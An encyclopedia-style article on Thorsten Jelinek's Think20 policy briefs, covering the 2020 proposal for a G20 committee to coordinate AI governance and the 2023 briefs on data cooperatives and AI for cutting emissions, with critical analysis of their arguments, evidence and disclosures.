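# Thorsten Jelinek's Think20 policy briefs on digital and AI governance

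## The Think20 and Jelinek's part in it

Thorsten Jelinek is a German policy researcher who works on digital governance, the rules and institutions that countries use to manage data, networks and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2020 he has co-written policy briefs for the Think20 (T20), the network of think tanks that advises the G20. These are short papers that each describe a problem and recommend how G20 governments should address it. One brief from 2020 proposed a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. Two from 2023 dealt with data cooperatives, which are member-owned organisations for managing and sharing data, and with the use of AI to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

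### The G20 and its think tanks

The G20 is a forum of major economies whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), puts their combined share at 85% of world GDP, over 75% of international trade and about two thirds of the world's population. Each year a different member holds the presidency, chairing the meetings and setting the agenda. Government work runs along two tracks, one handled by finance ministries and central banks and the other by sherpas, the officials who negotiate for each leader. The year leads up to a summit, where the leaders agree on a declaration.

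Görlich and Engels point out in *Tapping the Power of International Think Tank Cooperation* that the G20 has no basis in international law, so it cannot make binding decisions and nobody can hold leaders to the text they agree. This partly explains why it has no permanent secretariat, because in law there is no organisation for permanent staff to belong to. The country holding the presidency does the secretariat's job for a year, then hands over to the next.

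Politics probably matters at least as much as law here. In *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach (2020) reported a view among scholars that the "rotating secretariat" has kept the G20 alive because it lets the most powerful states and other players group together loosely. They also reported the complaint that this informality makes the G20 weak, and they saw continuing resistance to reform within the group. Görlich and Engels credit the G20's flexible agenda with its quick responses to the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, but they worry that urgent problems push slower ones aside.

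They also see a legitimacy problem in the G20, which speaks for much of the world but has no clear rule for membership. The G20 responds by listening to engagement groups, recognised non-governmental bodies such as the B20 for business, the C20 for civil society and the T20 for think tanks. The T20 grew out of a set of scholarly essays for the 2010 Seoul summit. Mexico's presidency made it official in 2012, and Germany's added task forces in 2017. Each T20 task force covers a theme and selects and reviews briefs, whereas the G20's own task forces are made up of governments. Later rounds added calls for papers and invitations to think tanks from Africa and from the host's own region, as Berger, Scholz and colleagues (2021) recount in *Proposals to make the T20 a more impactful, effective, and continuous think tank process*.

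In its *Final Communiqué* (2021), T20 Italy called the network the "ideas bank" of the G20. The description is roughly accurate, though governments need not act on the ideas. The T20 can raise subjects that governments have left off the agenda, make specific recommendations, and offer what Görlich and Engels call narratives, meaning reasons to cooperate that a negotiator can also use to win support at home. It has no vote and no part in drafting the leaders' declaration. It summarizes its own recommendations in a yearly, non-binding T20 communiqué.

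Continuity is also a weak point for the T20, because new institutes organise it every year. In 2021 T20 Italy was still proposing a log of past participants that one T20 secretariat could pass to the next. T20 Brasil, which ran the 2024 round, brought in institutions from Indonesia, India and South Africa to provide some continuity between presidencies.

Independence varies too. Görlich and Engels treat it as a condition for the T20 to be worth having, because a group that repeats the government's own thinking adds nothing. Yet two of the three organisers of T20 Brasil were state bodies: IPEA, a government research institute under the planning and budget ministry, and FUNAG, a public foundation attached to the foreign ministry. (Görlich and Engels are not neutral observers either. They work for the Global Solutions Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that advises the G20 and keeps an archive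 of T20 briefs.)

### From abstract to communiqué

T20 Brasil's *Communiqué and Implementation Roadmaps* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how briefs were chosen and written. The organisers set up six task forces, each led by one Brazilian and one foreign institution, and in December 2023 issued a call for abstracts that drew 914 submissions. The task forces reviewed the abstracts and returned them to the authors, who developed them into full briefs and submitted these for final approval. The T20 published 359 briefs by 1,749 authors, so roughly four in ten abstracts became briefs. The task force on digital transformation published 71 briefs from 192 abstracts.

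Each author team had to include members from different think tanks and countries, and the organisers rejected papers written by two cisgender men alone. Rules like these help explain why T20 briefs often have long author lists.

An idea in a published brief becomes a T20 recommendation only if it gets into the communiqué, and most of the material is left out. The 2020 brief by Jelinek and his co-authors went through peer review, but it still carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the T20 secretariat.

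In July 2024 T20 Brasil presented a communiqué with 40 recommendations, about one for every nine briefs. Five came from each task force, and ten more cut across all of them. Those ten largely rework the other 30, so there are fewer than 40 separate proposals. For instance, a plan for a new data governance forum called Data20 appears in both sets.

The digital task force had to condense its material even more, reducing 71 briefs to five recommendations. One was for a global framework for AI accountability. Its single paragraph covers risk monitoring, computing resources for poorer countries, retraining for women and minorities, working conditions in data work, and outside audits of high-risk systems. Dozens of authors could find a phrase of theirs in it, but the recommendations do not name the briefs behind them, so none could prove the connection from the communiqué alone.

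T20 Brasil first gave the text to G20 representatives at its midterm conference, then formally presented it to the coordinators of the sherpa and finance tracks on 4 and 24 July. In the four months left before the leaders met, the organisers produced 14 implementation roadmaps for some of the recommendations. These were meant to work out who would carry out each recommendation, in which forum and at what cost. The round closed with a T20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 11 and 12 November, a week before the leaders' summit. T20 Brasil's *Synthesis Report* (2024) also records a handover ceremony there, but the recipient was T20 South Africa, the next year's organiser, not the G20 presidency.

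The number of recommendations, their format and their timing varied from year to year. G20 Research Group's *2021 T20 Recommendations Realized*, a study from the University of Toronto, worked with 220 priority recommendations from the Italian round, more than five times Brazil's total. A year after Brazil, T20 South Africa's *T20 High-Level Recommendations* (2025) ran to eight pages. It synthesised task force statements, which the organisers planned to publish in full separately, so the content of a brief went through one more stage of summary. Mail & Guardian's *G20 think tanks call for an overhaul of IMF and World Bank* (2025) reports that the South African text was presented to officials at the third sherpa meeting, months before the Johannesburg summit.

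### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

The G20 had already adopted its AI Principles by the time Jelinek and his co-authors wrote about AI. It adopted them in 2019, under Japan's presidency, and took them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies. The OECD had adopted its Recommendation on AI only weeks earlier, in May 2019. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records an update in May 2024.

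There are five principles for those who build and run AI systems:

- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect human-centred values and fairness.
- It should be transparent and open to explanation.
- It should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for how it works.

Further recommendations are for governments to invest in research, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. Few people would object to these, which is partly why so many governments could agree to them. Through the G20, China, India and Russia also agreed to the OECD's language, although none of them is an OECD member.

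The principles are not binding. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) credits Japan with framing AI as a technology that promotes inclusive growth but also brings "societal challenges", a framing that later G20 documents kept. Saudi Arabia's presidency reaffirmed the commitments in 2020.

The G20 created no permanent body to follow up its 2019 AI principles. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed their committee to fill that gap and build on the principles. Ethical frameworks for AI had multiplied quickly, they wrote, but the means of governing it were still missing and would be much harder to achieve. Three years later, in *Advancing AI for Climate Action*, Jelinek, Bhave and colleagues (2023) made a similar complaint about climate policy. G20 leaders had recognised that AI could help with the UN's development goals, they wrote, but had set out no specific actions that joined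 digital policy to climate policy.

### Jelinek's career

Jelinek's background is as much in business as in research. He has a doctorate in social and political sciences from Cambridge, a master's degree in organisational and social psychology from the London School of Economics, and a first degree in business information systems from Berlin. He was an associate director at the World Economic Forum and worked for Siemens, Airbus, McKinsey, Bertelsmann, and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. His book *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* came out in 2023.

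The two affiliations most relevant to Jelinek's T20 work are the Taihe Institute, a think tank headquartered in Beijing, and the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. The 2020 brief lists him under Taihe, where he was Europe director, and both 2023 briefs list him under Hertie. The change does not mean he had left Taihe, since a profile from about 2024 still listed him as its Europe director alongside his Hertie fellowship. That profile is the older of two versions of *Thorsten Jelinek* by the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership on Earth data. Bylines usually name one employer, so the change need not be odd, but readers weighing proposals about cooperation between rival powers might reasonably want to know both affiliations.

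The best guide to Jelinek's current work is the newer version of his Group on Earth Observations profile, which includes publications from 2026. It lists him as managing director at Wermuth Asset Management in Berlin, research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance, and visiting professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in its institute for aerospace information research. The profile no longer mentions Taihe, and neither does a later author note at the German bookseller Schweitzer Online, which lists the Hertie School and the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead. Both texts probably come from Jelinek himself, so they are hardly independent, but he appears to have left his Taihe post at some point after 2024.

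He is also a co-founder of GemeinWerk, a venture that helped set up Bauform eG, a digital cooperative for Germany's construction industry. *Harnessing Digital Federation Platforms and Data Cooperatives to Empower SMEs* (Bühler, Calzada et al., 2023), which Jelinek co-wrote, includes GemeinWerk among the ten case studies used to support its proposals.

### His T20 briefs

The published briefs and his own publication list yield four titles. He may have written others, in these rounds or in different ones.

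| Year and presidency | Brief | Task force | Co-authors | Jelinek's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Saudi Arabia | *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 5, multilateralism and global governance | Kerimi, Wallach | First of 3 |
| 2021, Italy | *A New Vision for Infratech* | Not given in his list | Bühler and others | Second |
| June 2023, India | *Harnessing Digital Federation Platforms and Data Cooperatives to Empower SMEs and Local Small Communities* | 2, digital public infrastructure | Bühler, Calzada, Cane, Kapoor, Mannan, Mehta, Mookerjee, Nübel, Pentland, Scholz, Siddarth, Tait, Vaitla, Zhu | Fourth of 15 |
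| June 2023, India | *Advancing AI for Climate Action* | 4, clean energy and green transitions | Bhave, Buchoud, Bühler, Glauner, Inderwildi, Kraft, Mok, Nübel, Pathak, Some, Voss | First of 12 |

The 2021 entry has the least detail. "Infratech" is technology for infrastructure, and the brief's full title refers to federated data spaces, which also appear in the 2023 brief on cooperatives. Italy's round had one task force for digital transformation and another for infrastructure investment, and the brief could have suited either. It is not among the ten digital briefs in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Digital Transformation*, but that list may be incomplete.

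On the data cooperatives brief, the names after Bühler's are in alphabetical order, so Jelinek's fourth place doesn't indicate how much he wrote. On the climate brief, he is listed first and the other names follow alphabetically, which marks him as the lead author. The three names on the 2020 brief are also alphabetical, but the version of the proposal published in the journal *AI and Ethics* lists them as Jelinek, Wallach, Kerimi, so he seems to have led that one too.

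Michael Bühler, a professor of construction management at Konstanz, co-wrote three of the four briefs. Wendell Wallach worked on bioethics at Yale. The brief itself lists Danil Kerimi under the World Economic Forum, Jelinek's former employer, but the Global Solutions Initiative's archive page for that task force, *The Future of Multilateralism and Global Governance*, lists him under Kindwell, a Vancouver company.

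### What his biographies claim

Several biographies list the briefs and also say that the T20 considered them in its communiqués. *Dr. Thorsten Jelinek*, a 2022 profile by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described "his policy briefs" as "considered in previous T20 communiqués". The profile refers to more than one communiqué, but the table lists only two briefs from before the profile, and one of them is the infratech paper. An author note for his 2023 book at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln also refers to communiqués in the plural and adds that they went to the G20 leaders' summits. The later note at Schweitzer Online repeats this.

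The Group on Earth Observations makes a narrower claim in its profiles of Jelinek, about the 2020 brief alone. The brief "was part of" the T20 communiqué according to the version from about 2024, and "contributed to" it according to the latest version. The Hertie School made no such claim in its profile from 2024 or earlier, calling Jelinek only a "recurring member" of the Think20 who had co-written the 2020 brief.

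These verbs differ in strength. "Considered" is a weak claim, because a task force considers every brief it publishes and presumably many that it turns down. "Was part of" is stronger on its face, but it could be true just because a brief's title is listed in an annex, like the one in T20 Indonesia's 2022 *T20 Communiqué* that lists that year's briefs. "Contributed to" is true only if some recommendation in the 2020 communiqué resembles what Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach had proposed.

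## The 2020 proposal for a G20 committee on AI governance

Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach asked the G20 to set up a permanent Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (CCGAI). The committee would monitor the risks of AI, compare the rules that governments and international bodies were writing, and help those bodies work together. They knew that even this looked difficult to get from the G20 in 2020, so they also described a voluntary forum that could come first.

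### The argument

Jelinek and colleagues began with three forces that they thought were undermining AI governance:

- AI is a collection of different technologies. Its risks vary with the use, the industry and the place, and it changes faster than regulators can respond.
- Competition for leadership in AI encourages innovation, but it also weakens responsibility and concentrates resources in a few hands.
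- Countries with different cultures and political systems are adopting norms and regulations that conflict.

The field was already fragmented before AI became a major part of it. The proposal called it a regime complex, the international relations term for overlapping institutions and rules on one issue with no single authority above them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) listed some of the parts that dealt with AI at the time: UN agencies for labour, telecommunications and culture, the standards body ISO, and separate talks on road traffic and autonomous weapons. Most of these bodies existed before AI was a concern, and many had no good way to make anyone comply. The complex has grown a lot since. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 mapping of more than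 a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe and often doing similar work.

Jelinek and his co-authors granted that a decentralised system has advantages, since local and regional bodies are good at spotting problems and fitting solutions to their own needs. But they worried that if every state pursued digital sovereignty, or control over its own data and technology, without coordination, the result could be "digital nationalism" and a regime complex so dysfunctional that local efforts would fail as well. They concluded that only a globally coordinated approach would be effective.

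That last step is the weakest in the argument. Fragmentation could make local rules less effective without making them useless. And if distrust between states causes the fragmentation, a new committee that depends on their trust won't obviously fix it.

The authors chose the G20 because it influenced international policy and could build on its 2019 AI Principles. Its members also included the United States and China, whose rivalry was causing much of the trouble and whose participation mattered most.

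### How the committee would work

The authors described the CCGAI as a "metagovernor", which would coordinate the bodies that govern AI rather than govern AI directly. They gave the committee four features.

Under **comprehensive coordination**, the committee would work with the G20's task forces and engagement groups and with the main outside bodies working on AI and digital policy, and would divide responsibilities among them. Other organisations would carry out many of the tasks, but the committee would remain the main coordinator.

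Accountable procedures would be transparent, rule-based and supported by reasons. The committee would still keep some of the G20's informality. When members couldn't agree, it would need a set procedure for tolerating the disagreement while debate continued.

For strategic foresight, the committee would monitor AI and AI policy, give early warnings, and identify where existing rules agreed, clashed or left gaps. It would store its findings in the existing G20 Repository of Digital Policies.

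**Public consultation** would give civil society groups and countries outside the G20 a formal way to raise concerns, both through a separate secretariat and in official policy discussions. This would be a significant change because the G20 has no permanent secretariat, even for its own members.

The coordinating committee would sit at the top as a permanent body with a charter, made up of heads of state and government and "key non-state representatives". Its co-chairs would rotate every year. Below it, the proposal listed an advisory group, a working group, a cooperation accelerator, a policy incubator, and an observatory that would also run a help desk. It didn't explain how these bodies would divide the work, and some of their names are too vague to make their roles clear.

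The committee would judge its success by six criteria, which the authors adapted from research on climate governance and left largely undefined. In plain terms they are roughly these:

| Criterion | What it would ask |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the various rules fit together? |
| Accountability | Do those who make decisions have to answer for them? |
| Effectiveness | Do the rules achieve their purpose? |
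| Determinacy | Are they clear enough for people to know what to do? |
| Sustainability | Can the arrangements last? |
| Epistemic quality | Do they rest on sound knowledge? |

The committee's own foresight staff would do the measuring, and nobody outside the committee would be assigned to check it, which is an odd gap in a design that emphasizes accountability so heavily.

Setting all this up would require money and the agreement of every G20 member, and the authors feared that asking for both at once might make the plan fail. They therefore proposed starting with a Coordinating Forum for the Governance of AI (CFGAI), which would not require reforming the G20. Governments and other major stakeholders would take part voluntarily but regularly, discuss what a future committee should do, and follow up with joint declarations and tasks. If that went well, the forum would lead to the committee.

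### The risks and the agenda

Under the 2020 proposal, the committee would start by establishing a shared definition of AI and a shared understanding of its risks. The proposal divided these risks into direct threats and structural imbalances, as Jelinek had done in an earlier essay.

Direct threats affect a particular domain. Attackers can use AI to expand existing cyberattacks, target them better, or invent new kinds that damage physical systems such as power grids. Accidents are also direct threats, partly because attackers can learn to exploit them.

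Structural imbalances build up slowly and are harder to foresee, but the authors expected them to be more widespread. Their examples include mass job losses that hit low- and middle-income countries hardest, declining privacy and dignity, authoritarian states turning totalitarian, and democracies losing their institutions.

The split is useful because a government can respond to an attack on a power grid with a crisis plan, but such a plan does little about ten years of job losses. The categories do overlap in some cases. Jelinek and colleagues listed lethal autonomous weapons under structural imbalances because the weapons might prolong asymmetric conflicts, but an attack with one is also a direct threat.

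From this list of risks they derived seven themes for the agenda:

1. Digital sovereignty, and how to balance it with cooperation and fair competition.
2. An inclusive digital economy, with a just transition for workers.
3. Imbalances of market power, especially the needs of developing countries.
4. International security, including possible conventions on offensive cyber technology.
5. System failures and the exploitation of engineering flaws.
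6. AI for the common good, in areas such as decarbonisation, health and food.
7. The coordination system itself, since failed governance is also a risk.

The agenda is very large, and its fourth theme would take the G20 into security, which Jelinek and his co-authors admitted was generally outside the group's domain. They argued for an exception because disputes over AI security could further fragment the regime complex.

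### An invented example

Suppose two G20 members, Country A and Country B, both regulate an AI program that reads chest X-rays. Country A lets hospitals buy the program only after its regulator has inspected the patient records that the developer used to train it. Those records are in Country B, where privacy law forbids showing them to a foreign authority, so the developer can't sell the program in Country A as long as both rules stand.

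Staff at the committee's observatory could spot the conflict and compare the two rules. Public consultation would bring in hospitals, patient groups and countries outside the G20 that also want to buy the program. The working group might then suggest a compromise, such as having independent auditors inspect the records inside B and report only their conclusions to A. It could ask a standards body to define what such an audit should cover. If A and B both accepted the compromise, the committee could recommend it to other countries with the same problem.

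The CCGAI couldn't make A or B accept, because it would have no power to suspend A's rule, overturn B's privacy law or fine the developer. If B refused, the members would note the disagreement and keep talking.

Even then the comparison might be useful, since companies and smaller countries would at least know exactly where the conflict lay. But the proposal leaves open whether the observatory could publish it if B objected. This matters because a committee can put some pressure on its members by publishing awkward findings, but probably very little if it needs their permission first.

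### Tensions in the design

Jelinek and colleagues ruled out direct enforcement authority as neither feasible nor desirable, but they wanted the committee's procedures to be "sanctionable", which normally means that somebody can penalise those who break them. These positions are compatible if the penalties apply only to conduct inside the committee. For example, a member that withheld information from the observatory might lose its turn as co-chair. But they didn't specify any penalties or who would impose them, and it's hard to picture heads of government disciplining one another by consensus.

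There is a similar problem with treaties. The committee would not issue new governance instruments, only share its findings and promote instruments that others had made or proposed. Yet according to the brief, its coordinating work could also help prepare and negotiate international agreements and treaties, which are among the strongest instruments states have. Perhaps this means that the committee would host the negotiations and leave the signing to states. In the invented example, A and B could then bind themselves to joint audits through an agreement drafted at the CCGAI. This reading is coherent, but treaty negotiations need lawyers, government mandates and years of work, and a committee that took them on would be doing much more than coordinating.

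The need for consensus is a more serious problem. The G20 would need it to create the committee, and the members would then seek it for their recommendations and plans. States whose competition makes coordination necessary could therefore block it at either stage. Tolerating disagreement might work for X-ray software, but on offensive cyber technology, where some members would be discussing limits on their own capabilities, it could easily lead to no action.

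### Where the idea came from

Wallach had been developing the idea for years with Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University. Their 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Coordinating Technology Governance", used nanotechnology as an example. Campaign groups, companies and standards bodies had each produced frameworks for it. Marchant and Wallach saw strength in that variety, but without coordination the efforts never had much effect.

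In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) proposed an international committee for AI and robotics, with national and regional ones alongside it. They compared its role to that of an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument. The committee would have had several of the functions later proposed for the CCGAI, including giving early warning, finding gaps and overlaps, and providing a forum for stakeholders. Like the CCGAI, it was not meant to take over other institutions' authority.

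A year later, Wallach and Marchant (2019) restated the case for a new approach in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*. They described the "pacing problem", in which lawmaking is so slow that rules for a fast-moving technology either come too late or are already obsolete when they arrive. The 2020 brief cites this article for its central proposal.

Wallach and Marchant had imagined a body within the UN or a new non-governmental organisation. The biggest change in the G20 version was that Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach put heads of government in charge. That would give the committee more authority but also make it depend on relations between those governments.

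The 2020 brief also left out the most practical part of Wallach and Marchant's 2018 work, which explained how to enforce voluntary standards indirectly. Insurers could require companies to follow a code of conduct as a condition of cover, and funding agencies could do the same for grants. Courts could treat a recognised standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its own public commitments for deceiving consumers. A CCGAI that promoted such methods would have partly addressed the enforcement problem without power over states.

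The CFGAI had a forerunner too. The 2018 paper proposed starting with a Global Congress on the single question of when people should be allowed to use algorithms whose workings they can't fully explain. The Congress was supposed to produce preliminary guidelines, because Wallach and Marchant thought an agile process was worth pursuing only if it led to significant outcomes. By that standard the CFGAI looks weaker, since much of its work would be discussing the design of another body. An International Congress for the Governance of AI did take shape outside the G20. Its online speaker series opened in March 2021 with an overview of a proposed Global Governance Network for AI, according to Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021).

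Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi also published a version of their proposal in the journal *AI and Ethics*. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of proposals for international AI bodies, places the G20 committee among plans to adapt an existing institution. That is fair, although a chartered body with an observatory and a secretariat for outsiders would be a large addition to the G20.

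### The case for and against centralising

Cihon, Maas and Kemp published their paper on centralisation a few months before the brief. They used "centralisation" to mean the degree to which one global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue. The CCGAI would partly centralise AI governance, because it would coordinate and monitor but leave regulation to others.

They based the case for centralisation on the history of other treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and an amendment to address the conflict took decades. A central body might have noticed the problem sooner. Centralisation also saves money, which matters most to poorer countries and civil society groups that can't send people to every meeting. A strong institution can also influence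 others just by existing. Cihon and colleagues point to environmental treaties whose negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO).

However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Central institutions can also be fragile, because they give lobbyists a single target and a public failure can discredit later, better attempts. An institution that survives but achieves little may be even worse than one that fails, because it takes the place of a better one.

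A body can rarely have both many members and strict commitments. The Paris climate agreement gave up legal obligations so that the United States could join, but the United States still left. The CCGAI would include rival powers and give up enforcement, clearly favoring broad membership over strict commitments.

The historical evidence is mixed on two other matters. A fragmented system allows forum shopping, where states or campaigners take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property out of a UN forum friendlier to developing states, but campaigners also used it to win a treaty banning landmines after they left stalled talks. Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate on their own, though this can be slow. A patchwork of trade agreements took decades to grow into the WTO.

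Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could help, that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and that for the time being people should monitor whether the existing bodies were coordinating by themselves. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach cited the paper in support of several features of their committee, but they were much surer than Cihon and colleagues that the existing system would fail. Cihon and colleagues had mentioned governance coordinating committees as one of the more decentralised options, but placing such a committee under G20 leaders made it somewhat more centralised.

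The monitoring they recommended is close to what the CCGAI's observatory would do. An observatory without the summit-level committee would have been cheaper to try and easier to abandon.

### Obstacles and the authors' replies

The authors discussed the obstacles in a single paragraph near the end of the brief. They expected some resistance from the B20, the G20's business group, because large companies would want to keep their privileged, informal access to governments. In response, they proposed that the G20 form public-private partnerships around a vision of a "caring digital economy" and help ensure that essential digital resources are managed as common resources. This is unlikely to reassure a company whose profits depend on owning those resources. A seat on the committee would be a better offer, and the plan to include non-state representatives leaves room for one, but companies could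 then lobby from within the committee.

Another difficulty was overlap with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies had just launched. The brief said only that the CCGAI would complement it. A better argument would have been that a body including China would have a different job, because GPAI defined itself around human rights and shared democratic values, which Guey and colleagues treat as a condition of entry. Membership stayed divided, and Guey and colleagues describe how China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, open to any sovereign state with no test of values. They interpret the proposal as an attempt to contest existing institutions by building a new one. The brief had warned about "contested multilateralism" of this kind five years earlier.

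The authors responded to the G20's resistance to reform by arguing that middle powers have a strong interest in multilateral cooperation and would therefore want a CCGAI. They also limited the proposed reform to AI and offered the CFGAI, a forum that required no reform. These concessions are sensible, but a forum that requires nothing of its members gives them little reason to move on to the committee, and the authors set no date or condition for that move.

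They gave the same answer about middle powers to the problem of great-power competition, where it is much weaker. Middle powers can put a proposal on the agenda, particularly in a year when one of them holds the presidency, but they can't make Washington or Beijing agree to it. Cihon and colleagues noted that the states leading in AI may be among those most averse to global regulation of it, and that a central body might just add another layer of complexity if the underlying problem is geopolitical.

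*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) offers some evidence for a more hopeful view. It examined nine years of G20 documents and found a cooperative approach to AI that continued from one presidency to the next despite geopolitical tension. Rivals can therefore agree on texts about AI, but agreeing to a permanent committee that monitors their policies and reports conflicts between them would require much larger concessions.

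## The 2023 briefs on data cooperatives and on AI for cutting emissions

Most of the requests in Jelinek's two 2023 briefs were more modest than a committee of heads of government. In one, Bühler, Jelinek and their co-authors asked the G20 to support data cooperatives for small firms and communities. The other covered using AI to cut emissions from energy, transport, buildings, industry and farming.

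### How a data cooperative works

Bühler and colleagues worried that a few companies control most digital resources. Network effects make a service more valuable as more people use it, economies of scale make each extra user cheaper to serve, and lock-in makes it hard to leave. As a result, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) depend on platforms whose terms they can't influence, and have too little data of their own to build an alternative.

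A data cooperative would let its members bargain as a group. They own the cooperative, decide democratically how to manage and share their data, and keep control of what they contribute. Pooling matters because one member's data is worth very little alone. *Data Cooperatives as a Catalyst for Collaboration* (Bühler, Nübel and colleagues, 2023) puts the value of one person's Facebook data at about seven cents, while Facebook earned about $208 a year from each North American user. The point about pooling holds, although the comparison is a bit unfair because Facebook earns that money by selling advertising, not the data itself.

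The cooperative would work through an open digital federation platform, where participants keep their data on their own systems and share parts of it under common rules. An institution they all trust, called the federator, enforces the rules, and outside developers write the applications.

The construction industry shows why this might be useful. The owner, architect, engineers, contractors and suppliers on a building project each keep their own data, and nobody manages all of it. Even a large contractor can't do this, because it usually joins after the main planning is done. Software vendors host the shared data instead, and they set de facto standards faster than official standards bodies can.

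*Data Cooperatives as a Catalyst for Collaboration* proposes that construction firms act as the federator instead, through a cooperative. Each member would have one vote in a general assembly, which would elect the boards. A subcontractor could, for instance, let the main contractor see its delivery schedule but not its prices. The proposal is modeled on DATEV, a German cooperative that has provided tax advisers with shared data processing since the 1960s.

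Interviews and a survey in the industry suggested that firms withhold data mainly because they distrust their competitors, and less for technical reasons. This is a good argument for a cooperative, since German law requires cooperatives to serve their members. But members that bid for the same contract still have reasons to keep their best data to themselves. Giving each member one vote could also put off the largest firms, whose data the others probably want most.

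### The six recommendations

Bühler and colleagues attached a new body, event or tool to each of their six recommendations to the G20:

| Recommendation | What the G20 would launch or support |
|---|---|
| Encourage federation platforms and data cooperatives | Digital Innovation Hubs, where local groups develop digital tools |
| Harmonise policies and laws | A Digital Policy Innovation Lab to draft and test rules |
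| Provide funding | A Digital Entrepreneurship Challenge with prizes and mentoring, alongside grants and cheap loans |
| Build skills | Digital Skill-Share Networks for learning from peers |
| Cooperate and share knowledge | A yearly Global Digital Commons Summit |
| Monitor results | A public Digital Impact Dashboard |

The recommendations on law and funding matter most, because a cooperative can do little about either by itself, but they are vague. The authors warned that existing regulation may hinder cooperatives but didn't name a law that should change, and they proposed grants without suggesting an amount. The summit and the dashboard would need staff every year, which is a problem for a forum with no permanent secretariat.

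### What the case studies show

The authors wrote that evidence from ten case studies supported these recommendations. It is fair to test this claim against their own definition of a data cooperative, under which members should own the organisation, run it democratically, and use it to manage their data.

| Case | Label in the brief | What the brief describes | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
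| M-Pesa, Kenya | Platform | Mobile money service | No |
| eKutir, India | Data co-op | Social enterprise that advises small farmers | No sign of member ownership |
| Farmerline, Ghana | Data co-op | Agricultural technology company | No sign of member ownership |
| SOLshare, Bangladesh | Data co-op | Platform for trading solar power between homes | No sign of member ownership |
| Nubank, Brazil | Platform | Digital bank | No |
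| Halodoc, Indonesia | Platform | Telemedicine service | No |
| Zenzeleni, South Africa | Data co-op | Community-owned internet network | In part: a cooperative, but for internet access |
| GemeinWerk, Germany | Data co-op | Construction data cooperative, not yet operating | Planned |
| Barcelona and Salus Coop, Spain | None | City data projects, with Salus Coop mentioned in passing | Unclear |
| Driver's Seat, United States | Data co-op | Driver-owned cooperative for data on ride-hailing work | Yes |

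Only Driver's Seat clearly passes. Its members drive for companies such as Uber and Lyft and record their work on their phones. The cooperative pools the records, shows drivers how to earn more, sells data and insights to city agencies, and shares the profits among the members. The brief doesn't report how many drivers joined or how much more they earned.

M-Pesa and Nubank are in the list because they brought financial services to millions of people whom banks had neglected. But they are commercial services that did this without giving users ownership or a vote. If anything, they count against the thesis, since they suggest that an ordinary company can include poor customers and that scale helps it do so. The authors presented M-Pesa as a model whose benefits data cooperatives could extend to other sectors, but its success isn't evidence that cooperatives could do this.

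The labels on Farmerline, eKutir and SOLshare are a bigger problem. Farmerline pools data from several sources, but so does every large technology company. A cooperative is supposed to differ in who owns the pooled data and who votes on its use, and the descriptions of these three mention neither.

The brief's main economic figure has a similar weakness. The brief says that data access and sharing could contribute up to 4% of GDP, and it calls cooperatives "the key to unlocking this value". The longer journal version, *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons* (2023), gives a range of 1% to 2.5% of GDP when private-sector data is included, and up to 4% in some studies. The brief cites only the top of that range. The estimate also covers every kind of data sharing, so it can't show how much cooperatives would add.

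### GemeinWerk and disclosure

The brief doesn't disclose that Jelinek co-founded GemeinWerk. Its case study states that GemeinWerk Ventures and the Bavarian Construction Industry Association launched the cooperative, but its author list identifies Jelinek only as a visiting scholar at the Hertie School. The construction article by Bühler and colleagues, published four months earlier, lists him under GemeinWerk Ventures GmbH on its title page. The brief cites that article in its endnotes, so a reader who looked it up could have found the connection.

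In the article, the seven authors declared no conflict of interest, although the Bavarian association paid for the research, two of the authors worked there, and the interviewees were its members. The authors did report the funding and their affiliations.

GemeinWerk is only one of ten cases, and an author can reasonably write about a project he knows well. However, the brief recommended grants and cheap loans for ventures of this type, so it should have told readers that one of its authors was involved in one. GemeinWerk also had no results yet. *Data Cooperatives as a Catalyst for Collaboration* acknowledged that it had no usage data from the prototype and hadn't assessed the prototype's chances of success. The project did get at least as far as the founding of the cooperative Bauform eG.

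### What the journal version added

The same 15 people wrote *Unlocking the Power of Digital Commons*. They submitted it in April 2023 and it was published on 29 June, so it is more a companion to the brief than a follow-up. They were franker in places, conceding that M-Pesa "is not a data cooperative", but they continued to use Farmerline and SOLshare as examples of what cooperatives can do.

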